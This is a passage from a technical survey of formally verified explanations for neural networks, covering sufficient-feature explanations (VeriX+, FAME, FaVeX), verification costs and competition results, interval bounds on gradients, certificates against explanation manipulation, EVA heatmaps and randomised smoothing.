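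For a linear SVM, the error term is zero and the importance is the feature's weight times half the width of its range. In one of the paper's examples, the score is 0.5·x1 − x2, both features range over [−1, 1], and the importances are 0.5 and 1. A second example uses a quadratic kernel and gives ε₁ − 2ε₂ + ε_r, so the importances are 1 and 2. The squares in this SVM cancel when expanded by hand, and the score is exactly x1 − 2·x2. The error term comes only from approximating each square separately, which is another instance of the dependency problem, and it widens the score's range from [−3, 3] to [−4, 4].

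The range that the analysis computes is sound, but that doesn't make the ranking correct. The definition leaves out the error term, and for a non-linear SVM this term can contain a feature's entire effect. The paper has an example in a different context, an SVM with the score

2·x1² + 6.83·x2 + 1 (rounded),

analysed for x1 in [−1, 1] and x2 in [−0.293, 0]. The importance of x1 is 0, because x1² rises equally in both directions from the middle of the range and has no linear part there. But if x2 is −0.293, moving x1 from −1 to 0 changes the score from +1 to −1 and flips the class. The gradient fails in the same way at the peak of a probability curve, as Baehrens and colleagues noted. In the classifier with weights −0.8 and 2, abstract feature importance over the full range would also rank x2 first, since it doesn't take into account where the input lies within that range.

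Pal and colleagues use the importances to search for counterexamples when a proof fails. They set each feature to the end of its range that should bring the score closer to the other class, then check the actual prediction at that corner. If the class is the same, they split the set in half along the most important feature and repeat the search in each half. In the example with x1², all four corners of the set belong to one class, but the search finds a counterexample after two rounds of splitting.

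They apply both methods to fairness, which they define as giving similar people the same decision. The analysis certifies this for some share of the people in a test set, which gives a lower bound on the classifier's fairness, and the counterexamples give an upper bound. In their experiments, abstract feature importance also tracked the stability of SVMs under feature changes better than the established importance measures did.

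Models usually encode categories such as "red", "green" and "blue" as three features, exactly one of which is 1 while the others are 0. Intervals that cover "red or green" also include points such as (1, 1, 0) and (0.4, 0.8, 0), which don't stand for any colour. A proof over this larger set is valid but harder to obtain. For example, x² − 3x + 1 is 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1, but intervals give [−2, 2] for x in [0, 1]. Pal and colleagues therefore add a domain that stores the results for 0 and 1 separately, which loses no precision in this case.

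### What "correct by construction" covers

Pal and colleagues call their approximation of the SVM "correct-by-construction", meaning that it is sound because each of its steps is sound. Applied to an explanation, the phrase means only that the features are sufficient on the stated perturbation set. This claim requires no assumption about local linearity.

The proof guarantees only that the class stays the same, so free features can still affect the output. In the two-feature network, x1 is free, but varying it moves f between 0.5 and 0.7.

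The claim also fixes the explanation's features at exact values, so it doesn't cover an input with x2 = 0.51. The same analysis can often prove a broader claim. If x2 can be anywhere in [0, 0.8] and x1 is free, interval analysis gives f in [0.1, 0.7], which certifies "yes" for 80% of the square. A range like this is more useful to someone who doesn't know the model, and it avoids the problem that exact values have under Günther and colleagues' criterion.

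A sound explanation can still include features it doesn't need. FAME stops when it can't free another feature using its own bounds, but an exact verifier might still free one, so Boumazouza and colleagues call the result an abstract minimal explanation. Even a truly minimal explanation may not be the smallest. In one of their three-feature examples, {x2, x3} is minimal because neither feature is sufficient alone, but {x1} is also sufficient.

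The published definitions leave a small gap by allowing two classes to have equal scores. Boumazouza and colleagues accept a batch if Φ(A) is at most 0, and Bassan and colleagues accept an explanation if the predicted class's lowest score is at least as high as every rival's highest. When scores are equal, the predicted class may depend on how the software breaks ties. Requiring a strict inequality closes the gap.

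Rounding is a more serious problem. The proofs concern functions of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart. A network that adds 100,000,000 to a feature between 0 and 1 and then subtracts it therefore returns 0, whereas the real-number function returns the feature unchanged. An analyser can protect its own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The network's calculations also contain rounding errors, and the bounds must include them for the guarantee to hold for the software people run. These errors are usually tiny in trained networks, so they matter most when the certified margin is also tiny.

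The program that runs the analysis can also contain mistakes. FAME's bounds cover changes to at most m features, so they justify freeing at most m. But the paper's pseudocode checks whether the batch has at most m features before adding another, so a literal implementation could free m + 1. A single new proof for the finished explanation would catch such an error.

When the analysis can't certify a set of features, the user doesn't learn how often the class would change. In the two-feature network with both features free, the class is "no" on 10% of the square, but interval analysis would fail in the same way if the figure were 0.01%. Zhang and Wiklicky pass probability distributions through the network instead of sets. In one example, a ReLU unit adds two whole numbers from −3 to 3, with each value equally likely, and their analysis gives a probability of 4/7 that the unit outputs 0. They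 describe this as an average-case analysis, which isn't safe in the way the worst-case version is.

Finally, the guarantee covers only inputs in the perturbation set. A set that allows each pixel to change by 0.05 doesn't include a slight rotation of the image, which can turn pixels along an edge from black to white. A larger set can include such changes, but it also contains every exception in the smaller set, so enlarging the set never makes it possible to free more features. The bounds usually become looser too. If the set is large enough, the analysis may be able to certify only the complete list of features as an explanation.

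## What formal explanations achieve in practice, and at what cost

Researchers have computed proved explanations mainly for small image classifiers. A typical explanation contains one hundred to several hundred pixels and takes from a few seconds to several hours to compute.

### The VeriX baseline

*VeriX* (2022) runs the deletion algorithm on neural networks, with one proof per feature. VeriX+, its successor in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), usually needs fewer proofs. As Boumazouza and colleagues describe it, VeriX+ splits the remaining features into halves and tries to free a whole half with one proof. If the proof fails, it splits that half again, down to single features. If only one of 784 pixels has to stay in the explanation, this takes about 20 proofs instead of 784, but the reduction is smaller when hundreds have to stay.

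VeriX+ also chooses the order in which it tries the features. It lets each pixel vary on its own, computes how far the predicted class's score could fall, and starts with the pixels that lower it least. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) argue for ranking pixels instead by how much they can narrow the gap between the predicted class and its closest rival. A pixel that lowers every class's score by the same amount can't change the predicted class, but VeriX+ would put it late in the order.

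### FAME against VeriX+

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME, which frees many features with one batch certificate, with VeriX+ on four small networks. Two classify MNIST digits and two classify traffic signs, with one fully connected and one convolutional network for each task. The fully connected networks have only 20 hidden units. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The averages leave out images whose class can't change within the perturbation set, because the empty set is a sufficient explanation for them.

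| Network | VeriX+ | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 features, 13.9 s | 225.1 features, 8.8 s | 224.4 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 features, 56.7 s | 122.1 features, 5.6 s | 113.5 features, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313.4 features, 56.2 s | 332.7 features, 5.3 s | 332.7 features, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338.3 features, 185.0 s | 322.4 features, 7.4 s | 322.4 features, 138.1 s |

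Running FAME first made the final explanations 29% smaller and the computation 40% faster on the convolutional digit network. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, it made the computation six times as fast but the explanations 6% larger. Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, which isn't true of the traffic-sign network.

The results for this network also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The explanations averaged 243 features after one round of batch freeing but 333 after all the rounds. Later rounds can only shrink an explanation by freeing more features, so the two averages may cover different images.

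### The gap to a minimal explanation

FAME's explanations are minimal only relative to its linear bounds. Boumazouza and colleagues use an adversarial search to show that some features in an explanation are necessary, but the others might still be removable. On average, 104 of the 122 features in an explanation might be removable for the convolutional digit network, and 220 of the 322 for the convolutional traffic-sign network.

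The paper gives these counts as the distance to minimality, but they are only upper limits on that distance. When VeriX+ checked the candidates with Marabou, an exact solver, it freed about nine features per image on the digit network and none on the traffic-sign network, where the check added about 130 seconds per image. Assuming that Marabou resolved every query, FAME's explanations were already almost minimal, and most of the extra time went into confirming this.

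Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to a larger network, ResNet-2B, which has two residual blocks and classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. They allowed changes of up to 2/255 per colour value. They could not measure the gap on this network because VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory. One round of batch freeing freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, because the linear bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds with tighter bounds freed 476 pixels and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU.

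For the full procedure, which adds a final test of each remaining pixel, the paper reports only 241 freed pixels. An additional test can't reduce the number of freed pixels for a given image, and the paper doesn't explain the drop. The explanations contain about 550 or 780 pixels, depending on which figure is right, and either is more than half of the image. It is progress that FAME returned a proved explanation at all, but an explanation this large gives a reader little help.

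### Proving the explanation on a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each proof needs by running it on a smaller network. They first compute the range of each hidden unit's output over the perturbation set. They then delete a group of units from a layer, multiply each deleted unit's range by its outgoing weights and add the resulting intervals to the constants of the next layer. For example, if an S-shaped unit's output always lies between 0.99 and 1 and its outgoing weight is 2, the interval [1.98, 2] can replace its contribution to the next layer with very little loss.

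A proof for the smaller network also holds for the original, but merging loses precision because an interval doesn't record how a unit depends on the input. For example, if the output is 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1, linear bounds cancel the two units exactly. Merging both units into the constant prevents this cancellation, so the proof fails.

When a proof fails on the small network, the algorithm tests the counterexample on the original. If the class changes there too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the merging caused the failure, so the algorithm restores some of the deleted units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds another 10% at each step, up to the full network if necessary.

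Bassan and colleagues tested the method on three networks, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The standard method in the table runs the deletion algorithm on the full network.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish, standard | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time to finish, with merging | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
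| Time limit for the size comparison | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Pixels at the time limit, standard | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels at the time limit, with merging | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Merging reduced the computing time by 36% to 56%. Its explanations were smaller because the standard method had freed fewer pixels when it reached the time limit. Without a limit, both methods should arrive at the same explanation, because they try the features in the same order. The proof assumes that the verifier always reaches an answer on the full network, which an approximate verifier may fail to do.

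Adjusting the size of the network produced smaller explanations than any fixed size tested. With the digit network fixed at 10% of its units, each proof took only about 0.08 seconds, but so many proofs failed that the explanations still had 507 pixels after 100 seconds. At 90%, each proof took 0.25 seconds and the explanations had 373 pixels. The best fixed size, 50%, gave explanations of 286 pixels, compared with 204 for the adaptive method.

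For an aircraft taxiing network, Bassan and colleagues report 36 seconds per explanation, compared with 8,815 seconds in the VeriX paper. The two papers use different verifiers, so we can't attribute the whole difference to merging.

They also checked explanations from Anchors and SIS, two methods that rely on sampling or heuristics to look for a small set of features that preserves the prediction. For the digit network, 25% of the Anchors explanations and 22% of the SIS explanations were sufficient. For CIFAR-10, the shares were 3% and 0%. A verifier can fail to prove a true claim, so the real shares may be higher unless every failure came with a counterexample. Ignatiev and colleagues had found similar failures in boosted trees, but these results are for neural networks.

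### Why the proofs are expensive

A single input with a different class shows that a set of features isn't sufficient, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Finding such an input can be very hard, and the verification problem is NP-complete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which each network encodes a logical formula, with one input for each true-or-false variable. Half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half rules out values between 0 and 1. An input with the forbidden output exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. A verifier that handled all such networks quickly would therefore solve all such formulas quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

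Finding a minimal explanation takes at most one exact proof per feature. A minimum explanation, the smallest of all sufficient sets, is harder to find. To decide whether some set of at most k features is sufficient, a program has to find the right set and prove that no permitted input changes the class. An image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sets, and checking any one of them is a full verification problem. Questions of this form belong to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Bassan and colleagues cite Barceló et al. (2020) and several later papers on how hard it is to compute explanations with guarantees for neural networks.

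For a linear model with two classes, even the minimum explanation is easy to find by first freeing the features that reduce the margin least. Finding it is harder for neural networks because the effect of freeing one feature depends on which others are free.

FAME avoids this dependence by working with linear bounds. It chooses greedily which features to free, and in a single round an exact optimiser freed only six to nine more features on average and took 9 to 13 times as long.

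### The networks that verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on a shared set of problems. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a GPU. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases according to whether a unit is on or off.

Ladner and colleagues list competition networks from a few hundred parameters up to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier. A network can be included even if verifiers can prove little about it. The VGG-16 problems range from letting one pixel change to letting all 150,528 input values change, and proofs are much easier when only a few values can change.

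Tests on classifiers trained to be easier to verify give a better idea of the limits. The competition organisers ran α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks for small photographs, with 10,000 test images per network and up to 1,000 seconds per image. It left 5% of cases undecided overall and 14% for the hardest network. That network classified 85% of the unaltered images correctly, but the organisers could certify that the classification stayed correct under all changes of up to 2/255 for only 60% of the images.

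These runs needed one decision per image, whereas an explanation may need one per pixel. If the decision for each of the 1,024 pixels in a small photograph reached a 1,000-second limit, a single explanation would take almost 12 days. The proofs also get harder as the deletion algorithm proceeds, because each feature it frees enlarges the set that the next proof has to cover.

Verification of transformers is still at an early stage. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to simplify verification. The largest language models for which Golden computed linear maps have almost a million times as many parameters.

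Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. A proved explanation therefore depends on the verifier's code being correct. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for the competition.

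### When the verifier runs out of time

According to De Palma and colleagues, researchers have computed minimal explanations only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger networks, they set a time limit for each proof and keep every feature for which the verifier does not finish in time. The explanation is still sufficient, but many of its features may be unnecessary.

De Palma and colleagues tried this on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, with a limit of 60 seconds per proof. After several hours per image, the verifier had found no counterexamples. Every feature in these explanations was included because the verifier had timed out, so the explanations' size reflected the verifier's limits more than the network's behaviour.

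They therefore sort the features into three groups. Invariants are features that the verifier has proved can vary without changing the class. Counterfactuals are features for which it found an input with a different class. Unknowns are features for which it reached no answer. While testing later features, the method also lets the unknowns vary, which enlarges the set of possible inputs and makes counterexamples easier to find. Counterfactuals and unknowns together form a sufficient explanation.

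In their example with nine features, the verifier proves that the first five can vary, finds a counterexample for the sixth and runs out of time on the seventh. If the seventh is then held fixed, the verifier also proves that the eighth can vary, and the explanation consists of features 6, 7 and 9. If the seventh varies instead, the verifier finds counterexamples for both the eighth and the ninth, so the explanation grows to features 6, 7, 8 and 9.

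A counterfactual is therefore not always a necessary feature. Feature 8 changes the class only when feature 7 varies too, and feature 7 is already part of the explanation. The example also conflicts with De Palma and colleagues' definition, which doesn't allow the explanation to contain a feature that the verifier can free alongside the invariants. The new method does give evidence about which features can help to change the class. For one handwritten digit with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, the standard explanation covers a large part of the image. The counterfactuals cover only a small part, and De Palma and colleagues say these pixels point to a recognisable change into another digit.

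The FaVeX algorithm saves time in several ways. It starts by testing groups of features, as VeriX+ does, but gives each group only a tenth of the usual time limit. Once a test on a single feature fails, it stops testing groups, because further groups rarely succeed. It also reuses the case splits from earlier proofs.

### Explanations with hundreds of pixels

LIME shows a user a few superpixels, whereas an explanation proved sufficient may contain hundreds of scattered pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that because the proof already guarantees sufficiency, only size is left for comparing such explanations, and a smaller one is strictly better. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but a person may find 150 adjoining pixels easier to understand than 110 scattered ones.

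Bassan and colleagues partly address the problem of size. Their method produces a series of shrinking explanations as the network grows, so users can see which pixels it freed early and which it could free only later. In their explanations of traffic sign images, on average 93% of the pixels were within the sign's annotated region, compared with 60% for Anchors. They don't report how much of each image the annotated regions cover, so one can't tell how far either figure is above chance.

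Both papers measure the size of explanations and the time needed to compute them, but not whether the explanations help people understand a network better or make better decisions. These experiments therefore provide no support for the claim that proved explanations are more useful to people.

A test with users could also show whether they misread the free pixels. One explanation of a traffic sign leaves out the red circle around the sign, and Bassan and colleagues remark that the circle doesn't seem very important. But the proof only covers changes of up to 0.01 per colour value, so it doesn't show that the network would give the same answer if the circle were blue or missing.

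### The choice of perturbation set

The size of an explanation depends strongly on the radius, which is how much each pixel may change. For Bassan and colleagues' digit network, the average size rose from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. Boumazouza and colleagues write that size is inversely related to the radius, but the reason they give is that bounds are looser at larger radii, which would make explanations larger.

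A network's prediction can stay the same under small changes to a pixel and still change under large ones, so an explanation's dependence on the radius isn't a defect in itself. But an explanation is incomplete without its radius. One could also compute explanations for several radii, because a set of features that is sufficient for a large radius is also sufficient for every smaller one.

Proofs for small radii cover few of the changes people care about. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 allows changes of about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white. Bassan and colleagues used a radius of 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because the network wasn't very robust, which allows changes of only about a quarter of one step. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, so the perturbation set contains no other image that a camera or photo program would save. The proof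 is correct for real-valued inputs but has almost no practical value for stored photographs.

Large radii cause the opposite problem. If every pixel can take any value, most of the permitted images look like noise, and the explanation has to include some features only because the network misclassifies images that nobody will ever give it.

One way to avoid both problems is to build the perturbation set from realistic changes. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that places an image generator, trained to shear digits, in front of a digit classifier. The verifier varies the generator's settings instead of the pixels, so every image in the set is a sheared digit as long as the generator works properly. But the features are now the generator's settings instead of pixels, so an explanation would name settings that may mean nothing to a user.

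Realistic changes can also be small. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. For text, the safeNLP benchmark represents each sentence as a list of 30 numbers and draws a box around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. Bassan and colleagues found explanations that used about seven of the 30 numbers in under a second. But the box may contain points that don't correspond to any sentence, and a reader can't interpret the individual numbers.

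### Feature order and competing explanations

The size of an explanation also depends on the order in which the deletion algorithm tries the features. Explanations for the digit network averaged 153 pixels when Bassan and colleagues started with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive, 176 when they ordered the pixels by SHAP scores, and 231 when they went through the image from one end to the other. All of these explanations are sufficient, so the order affects their size but not their correctness.

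FAME, which Boumazouza and colleagues present as needing no feature order, chooses its batches without one by using the linear bounds to estimate each feature's effect. But its final stage still tests the remaining features one at a time, and a different choice of batches could lead to a different explanation.

A prediction can have very many minimal explanations. Suppose a model has ten features that are each 0 or 1, and it outputs "yes" if at least six of them are 1. If all ten are 1, any six features form a minimal explanation, so there are 210 of them, and no feature appears in all of them. A user who sees only one explanation might conclude that the other four features don't matter, although the model treats all ten the same way.

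Networks trained on real data show the same effect. VeriX+ alone and FAME followed by VeriX+ both aim for minimal explanations of the same predictions, but on the convolutional digit network the average explanation sizes were 160 and 114, respectively. At least some of these predictions must therefore have more than one minimal explanation, unless time limits kept VeriX+ from finishing.

A sufficient explanation identifies one set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class, and it remains correct even if other such sets exist. It therefore shows a user which features to hold fixed to keep a decision. But if a particular feature, such as an applicant's age, is missing from the explanation, the user can't conclude that it played no role, because another explanation may include it.

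A feature belongs to every sufficient explanation exactly when changing it, with all the others held fixed, can change the class. If it can't, the other features together form a sufficient explanation without it. Checking this takes one proof per feature, and the proofs can run in parallel. For images with small perturbations, the check will often find no features that belong to every explanation, because changing a single pixel slightly rarely changes the class. It is likely to be more useful for tabular data, where one feature such as income can decide the outcome.

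## Guarantees for gradients and attributions over a region

A sufficient explanation guarantees that the class stays the same, but it doesn't bound how strongly any feature influences the output. A reader of a gradient map may want to know whether its signs and rankings also hold for slightly different inputs. An analyser can check this by computing, for each entry of the gradient, a range that holds at every input in the perturbation set.

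### Passing bounds through the backward computation

For a ReLU network with two hidden layers, the gradient is the product W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, where the W's are the weight matrices and the D's record which units are on. To bound the gradient over a region, the analyser first passes intervals forward through the network. It then gives each unit a slope of 1 if the unit must stay on throughout the region, 0 if it must stay off, and the interval [0, 1] if it could be on or off.

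The analyser then works backwards from the output, as in an ordinary gradient calculation. Suppose the derivative arriving at a unit from the layer above lies in [1, 3]. The unit passes back [1, 3] if it is on, 0 if it is off, and [0, 3] if it is undecided. The analyser multiplies these intervals by the weights and adds them to get the intervals for the layer below, and continues until it has one interval per input feature.

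The slope interval [0, 1] also covers the hinge, where the ReLU has no derivative. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022) make this rigorous with the Clarke derivative in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*. At a hinge, the Clarke derivative consists of the limits of the slopes at nearby points and every value between those limits.

In the two-feature network f = 0.5 + 0.2·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 0.6), the second ReLU is on in part of the unit square and off in the rest. ∂f/∂x2 therefore lies in −2·[0, 1] = [−2, 0], while ∂f/∂x1 is 0.2 wherever x1 is positive. If each feature changes by less than 0.1 from (0.5, 0.5), the second ReLU stays off and ∂f/∂x2 is 0.

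The interval [−2, 0] proves that raising x2 never raises the output on the square, which the gradient at one point can't establish. The ranking may not hold over the whole square, because the interval allows the slope for x2 to be smaller or larger in size than the 0.2 for x1.

Gradient bounds can also prove local linearity. Let rⱼ be the largest distance between ∂f/∂xⱼ at the input x and any value in its interval. At every point on the line from x to x + δ, entry j of the gradient differs from its value at x by at most rⱼ, so

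|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ| ≤ Σ rⱼ·|δⱼ|.

If x₂ rises from 0.5 to 1 in the example, r₂ is 2 and the bound is 1, compared with an actual error of 0.8. Unlike the Taylor bound, this bound stays valid across hinges. Within the radius that Lee and colleagues calculate, the gradient is constant, so the error is zero. Gradient bounds extend the guarantee to larger sets, where the error may not be zero.

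Wide intervals don't prove that a network is non-linear, because the analysis itself can widen them through the dependency problem, which also occurs in the backward pass. For example, 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is constant, so its slope is always 0. But for x in [−1, 1], each ReLU can be active or inactive, so its slope interval is [0, 1], and subtracting the two intervals gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

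### Certifying gradients against manipulation

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) uses interval bounds on the gradient to rule out attacks like those of Ghorbani and Dombrowski. The bounds take about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes, and they form a box that contains every gradient map an attacker could obtain by changing the input within the perturbation set. The same method can let the weights vary by a small percentage, which covers tampering with the model.

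Suppose an attacker wants to produce a target map. The closest map in the box takes the target's value at each pixel where that value lies within the pixel's interval, and the nearer end of the interval at every other pixel. If the mean squared difference between this map and the target exceeds a chosen threshold, no permitted change can make the attack succeed. In the two-feature network over the unit square, an attacker might want the map (0.2, 1), which would suggest that raising x2 helps. The closest point in the box is (0.2, 0), with a mean squared difference of 0.5, so any threshold below 0.5 rules out the attack. For manipulations towards any target, the distance from the original gradient to the farthest corner of the box limits how much the map can change.

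An attack may be impossible even when a certificate fails. The example's box contains the map (0.2, −1), but inside the network's linear regions the gradient is always either (0.2, 0) or (0.2, −2).

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on two financial datasets, MNIST digits and three sets of small medical images. For the medical images, they obtained useful certificates only for networks they had trained for this purpose. On chest X-rays, the explanations of an ordinarily trained network withstood the attacks well, but the method couldn't certify them. The interval bounds were too loose to establish whether the explanations were stable or a stronger attack could have succeeded.

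The specially trained networks did much better. For fully connected digit classifiers, Wicker and colleagues proved that no image in the entire input space has a gradient map close to any of twenty targets, each of which highlights a five-by-five block near a corner. The guarantee covers only those targets. Digits seldom reach the corners, so pixels there are of little use for classification.

The method doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, and its bounds are too loose for networks as large as VGG-16. The largest networks Wicker and colleagues report are convolutional, with just over half a million parameters.

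This kind of certificate guarantees only that explanations stay similar. The interval for each feature is more informative because it also bounds how much that feature can matter.

### Following derivatives forward

An analyser can also compute derivatives forwards through the network, alongside the values, instead of backwards. Laurel and colleagues' tool DeepJ stores two intervals for each quantity, one for its value and one for its derivative with respect to a chosen variable. This takes a separate pass for each variable, so it is slow for thousands of pixels but fast for a few settings that change the whole image, such as the amount of haze or the angle of rotation.

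In a small example from the paper, a network takes two pixels and has two outputs, and the strength of a contrast change varies from 0 to 0.1. DeepJ bounds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to this strength by [−0.01, 0.19] and [−0.84, 0.012]. Neither output can therefore change faster than 0.84 per unit of strength. Both intervals contain zero, so the analysis can't prove that either output only rises or only falls as the strength increases.

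On a convolutional network with more than 62,000 units that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, DeepJ's median analysis time was 15 seconds for haze or contrast and under 1.4 minutes for rotation. DeepJ can also account for floating-point rounding, which took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long but barely changed the computed bounds. An interval for haze shows how sensitive a prediction is to fog, but it doesn't identify the pixels responsible.

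A later tool replaces intervals with zonotopes, which record how quantities depend on each other. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation*, apply zonotopes to networks with softplus units, the smooth alternative to ReLU. The first derivative of softplus, s, is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and the second derivative is s·(1 − s). If s lies in [0.4, 0.6], interval arithmetic gives [0.16, 0.36] for the second derivative, because it treats the two factors as independent. A zonotope writes them as 0.5 + 0.1ε and 0.5 − 0.1ε, with ε between −1 and 1. The linear terms in ε cancel in the product, which leaves [0.24, 0.26], close to the true range of [0.24, 0.25].

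For a small network with five inputs, each free to vary by 0.01, zonotopes gave bounds 4.2 to 4.8 times narrower than intervals for first derivatives and 3.9 to 7.0 times narrower for second derivatives. The first-derivative analysis took 0.014 seconds with zonotopes and 0.009 seconds with intervals. For digit classifiers under haze, the advantage grew with depth, from at most about 5 times for a three-layer network to about 200 times for a five-layer one. The largest improvement in the study was 11,850 times.

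Ratios this large show how loose interval bounds become, but not how close zonotope bounds are to the true range. Zonotope bounds can be very loose too. *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Qian and colleagues, 2023) reports bounds on a convolutional network's rate of change up to 2,750 times tighter than those of the best existing zonotope analysis.

Bounds on second derivatives can show how accurate a gradient explanation is. If no second derivative exceeds h in absolute value over the region, and five inputs each change by up to 0.01, the first-order estimate is off by at most ½·25·0.0001·h = 0.00125·h. Proposition 9 of Günther and colleagues requires a provider to guarantee a limit on how fast the gradient changes, and bounds on second derivatives could also supply that limit. But the analysis differentiates with respect to only two variables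 at a time, and the number of second derivatives grows from 15 for five inputs to 307,720 for a digit image with 784 pixels.

### Heatmaps from verified bounds

EVA (Explaining using Verified Perturbation Analysis) ranks features by how much they could help change the class, instead of by their slopes. *Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2023) introduces it as the first explanation method guaranteed to cover its whole set of perturbations. LIME samples only a small part of its perturbation set, because an image with 64 superpixels has more than 10¹⁹ on/off combinations.

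EVA uses a quantity called adversarial overlap, which is the largest amount by which any rival class's score can exceed the predicted class's score within the perturbation set B:

AO(B) = max over inputs in B and rival classes c′ of [ f_c′ − f_c ].

A verifier can't usually compute this maximum exactly, so EVA uses an upper bound: the highest upper bound among the rival classes minus the lower bound for the predicted class. If the result is negative, no input in B changes the class. EVA then fixes a group of features u at their original values, computes the bound for the smaller set B_u, and scores the group by the decrease:

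EVA(u) = bound on AO(B) − bound on AO(B_u).

In the two-feature network, "yes" has the score f and "no" has the score 0. When both features vary over the unit square, f can fall to −0.3, so the overlap is 0.3. Fixing x1 at 0.5 reduces the overlap to 0.2, and fixing x2 at 0.5 reduces it to −0.5. These reductions give importances of 0.1 for x1 and 0.8 for x2, the opposite of the gradient's ranking.

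The guarantee applies to each bound but not to the importance score, because the difference between two upper bounds doesn't bound the difference between the true values. Suppose we add a third feature to the network through the term ReLU(x3) − ReLU(x3), with x3 between 0 and 1. This feature has no effect on the output, but interval analysis treats the two units separately, which adds 1 to the overlap bound whenever x3 is free. Fixing x3 removes this error, so EVA gives x3 an importance of 1 and ranks it above x2.

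Tighter bounds should therefore improve the heatmaps. Fel and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits by dividing each image into a 12-by-12 grid and scoring every cell. In the table, deletion measures the class score as the highest-ranked cells are replaced, so lower values are better. Insertion measures the score as those cells are restored, so higher values are better.

| Method of computing the bounds | Average bound on the overlap | Deletion | Insertion |
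|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.588 |
| Forward linear bounds | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.580 |
| Backward linear bounds (CROWN) | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.607 |
| All three combined | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.736 |

The tightest bounds gave by far the best heatmaps. Forward linear bounds, though much tighter than interval bounds, did not give better heatmaps, so the average tightness of the bounds doesn't fully determine the quality of the ranking.

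On deletion, EVA also did much better than the plain gradient, which scored 0.193 on MNIST. Another test measured the smallest change to the highest-ranked cells that could flip the class, where lower is again better. The plain gradient almost matched EVA on this test, at 0.071 against 0.069 on MNIST and 0.026 against 0.025 on CIFAR-10. Whether the verified bounds improve on the gradient therefore depends heavily on the quality measure.

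The verifier couldn't handle the whole VGG-16 network for large ImageNet photographs, so Fel and colleagues use a hybrid version. It samples random changes to the image, records the range of each activation at the penultimate layer, and computes verified bounds for the rest of the network from these ranges. A finite sample may miss the true extremes, so the ranges can be too narrow, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrid sacrifices the theoretical guarantees.

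The sampled ranges can be far too narrow when many pixels contribute to one activation. Suppose a unit sums 1,000 pixels with weights of 1, and each pixel can change by up to 0.05. The sum can change by up to 50, but random changes mostly cancel, so a thousand uniform samples will typically stay within about 3 of the original value. In VGG-16, almost all the non-linear computation takes place before the penultimate layer, in the part of the network where the hybrid relies on sampling.

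The ImageNet heatmaps still had the best insertion score of the eleven methods, and the second-best result on a test based on small changes that flip the class. Computing a hundred heatmaps took about 108 minutes. The scores support the hybrid as a heuristic, but its bounds don't prove anything about the perturbation set.

### Guarantees by averaging over random changes

Smoothing can provide guarantees without analysing the network's weights. In randomised smoothing, one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the most frequent class has probability p and there are only two classes, the majority decision can't change within a Euclidean distance of

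R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. That is a small distance for a large image. If every one of a photograph's 150,528 values changes by the same amount, each can change by only 0.0015, less than half a grey level.

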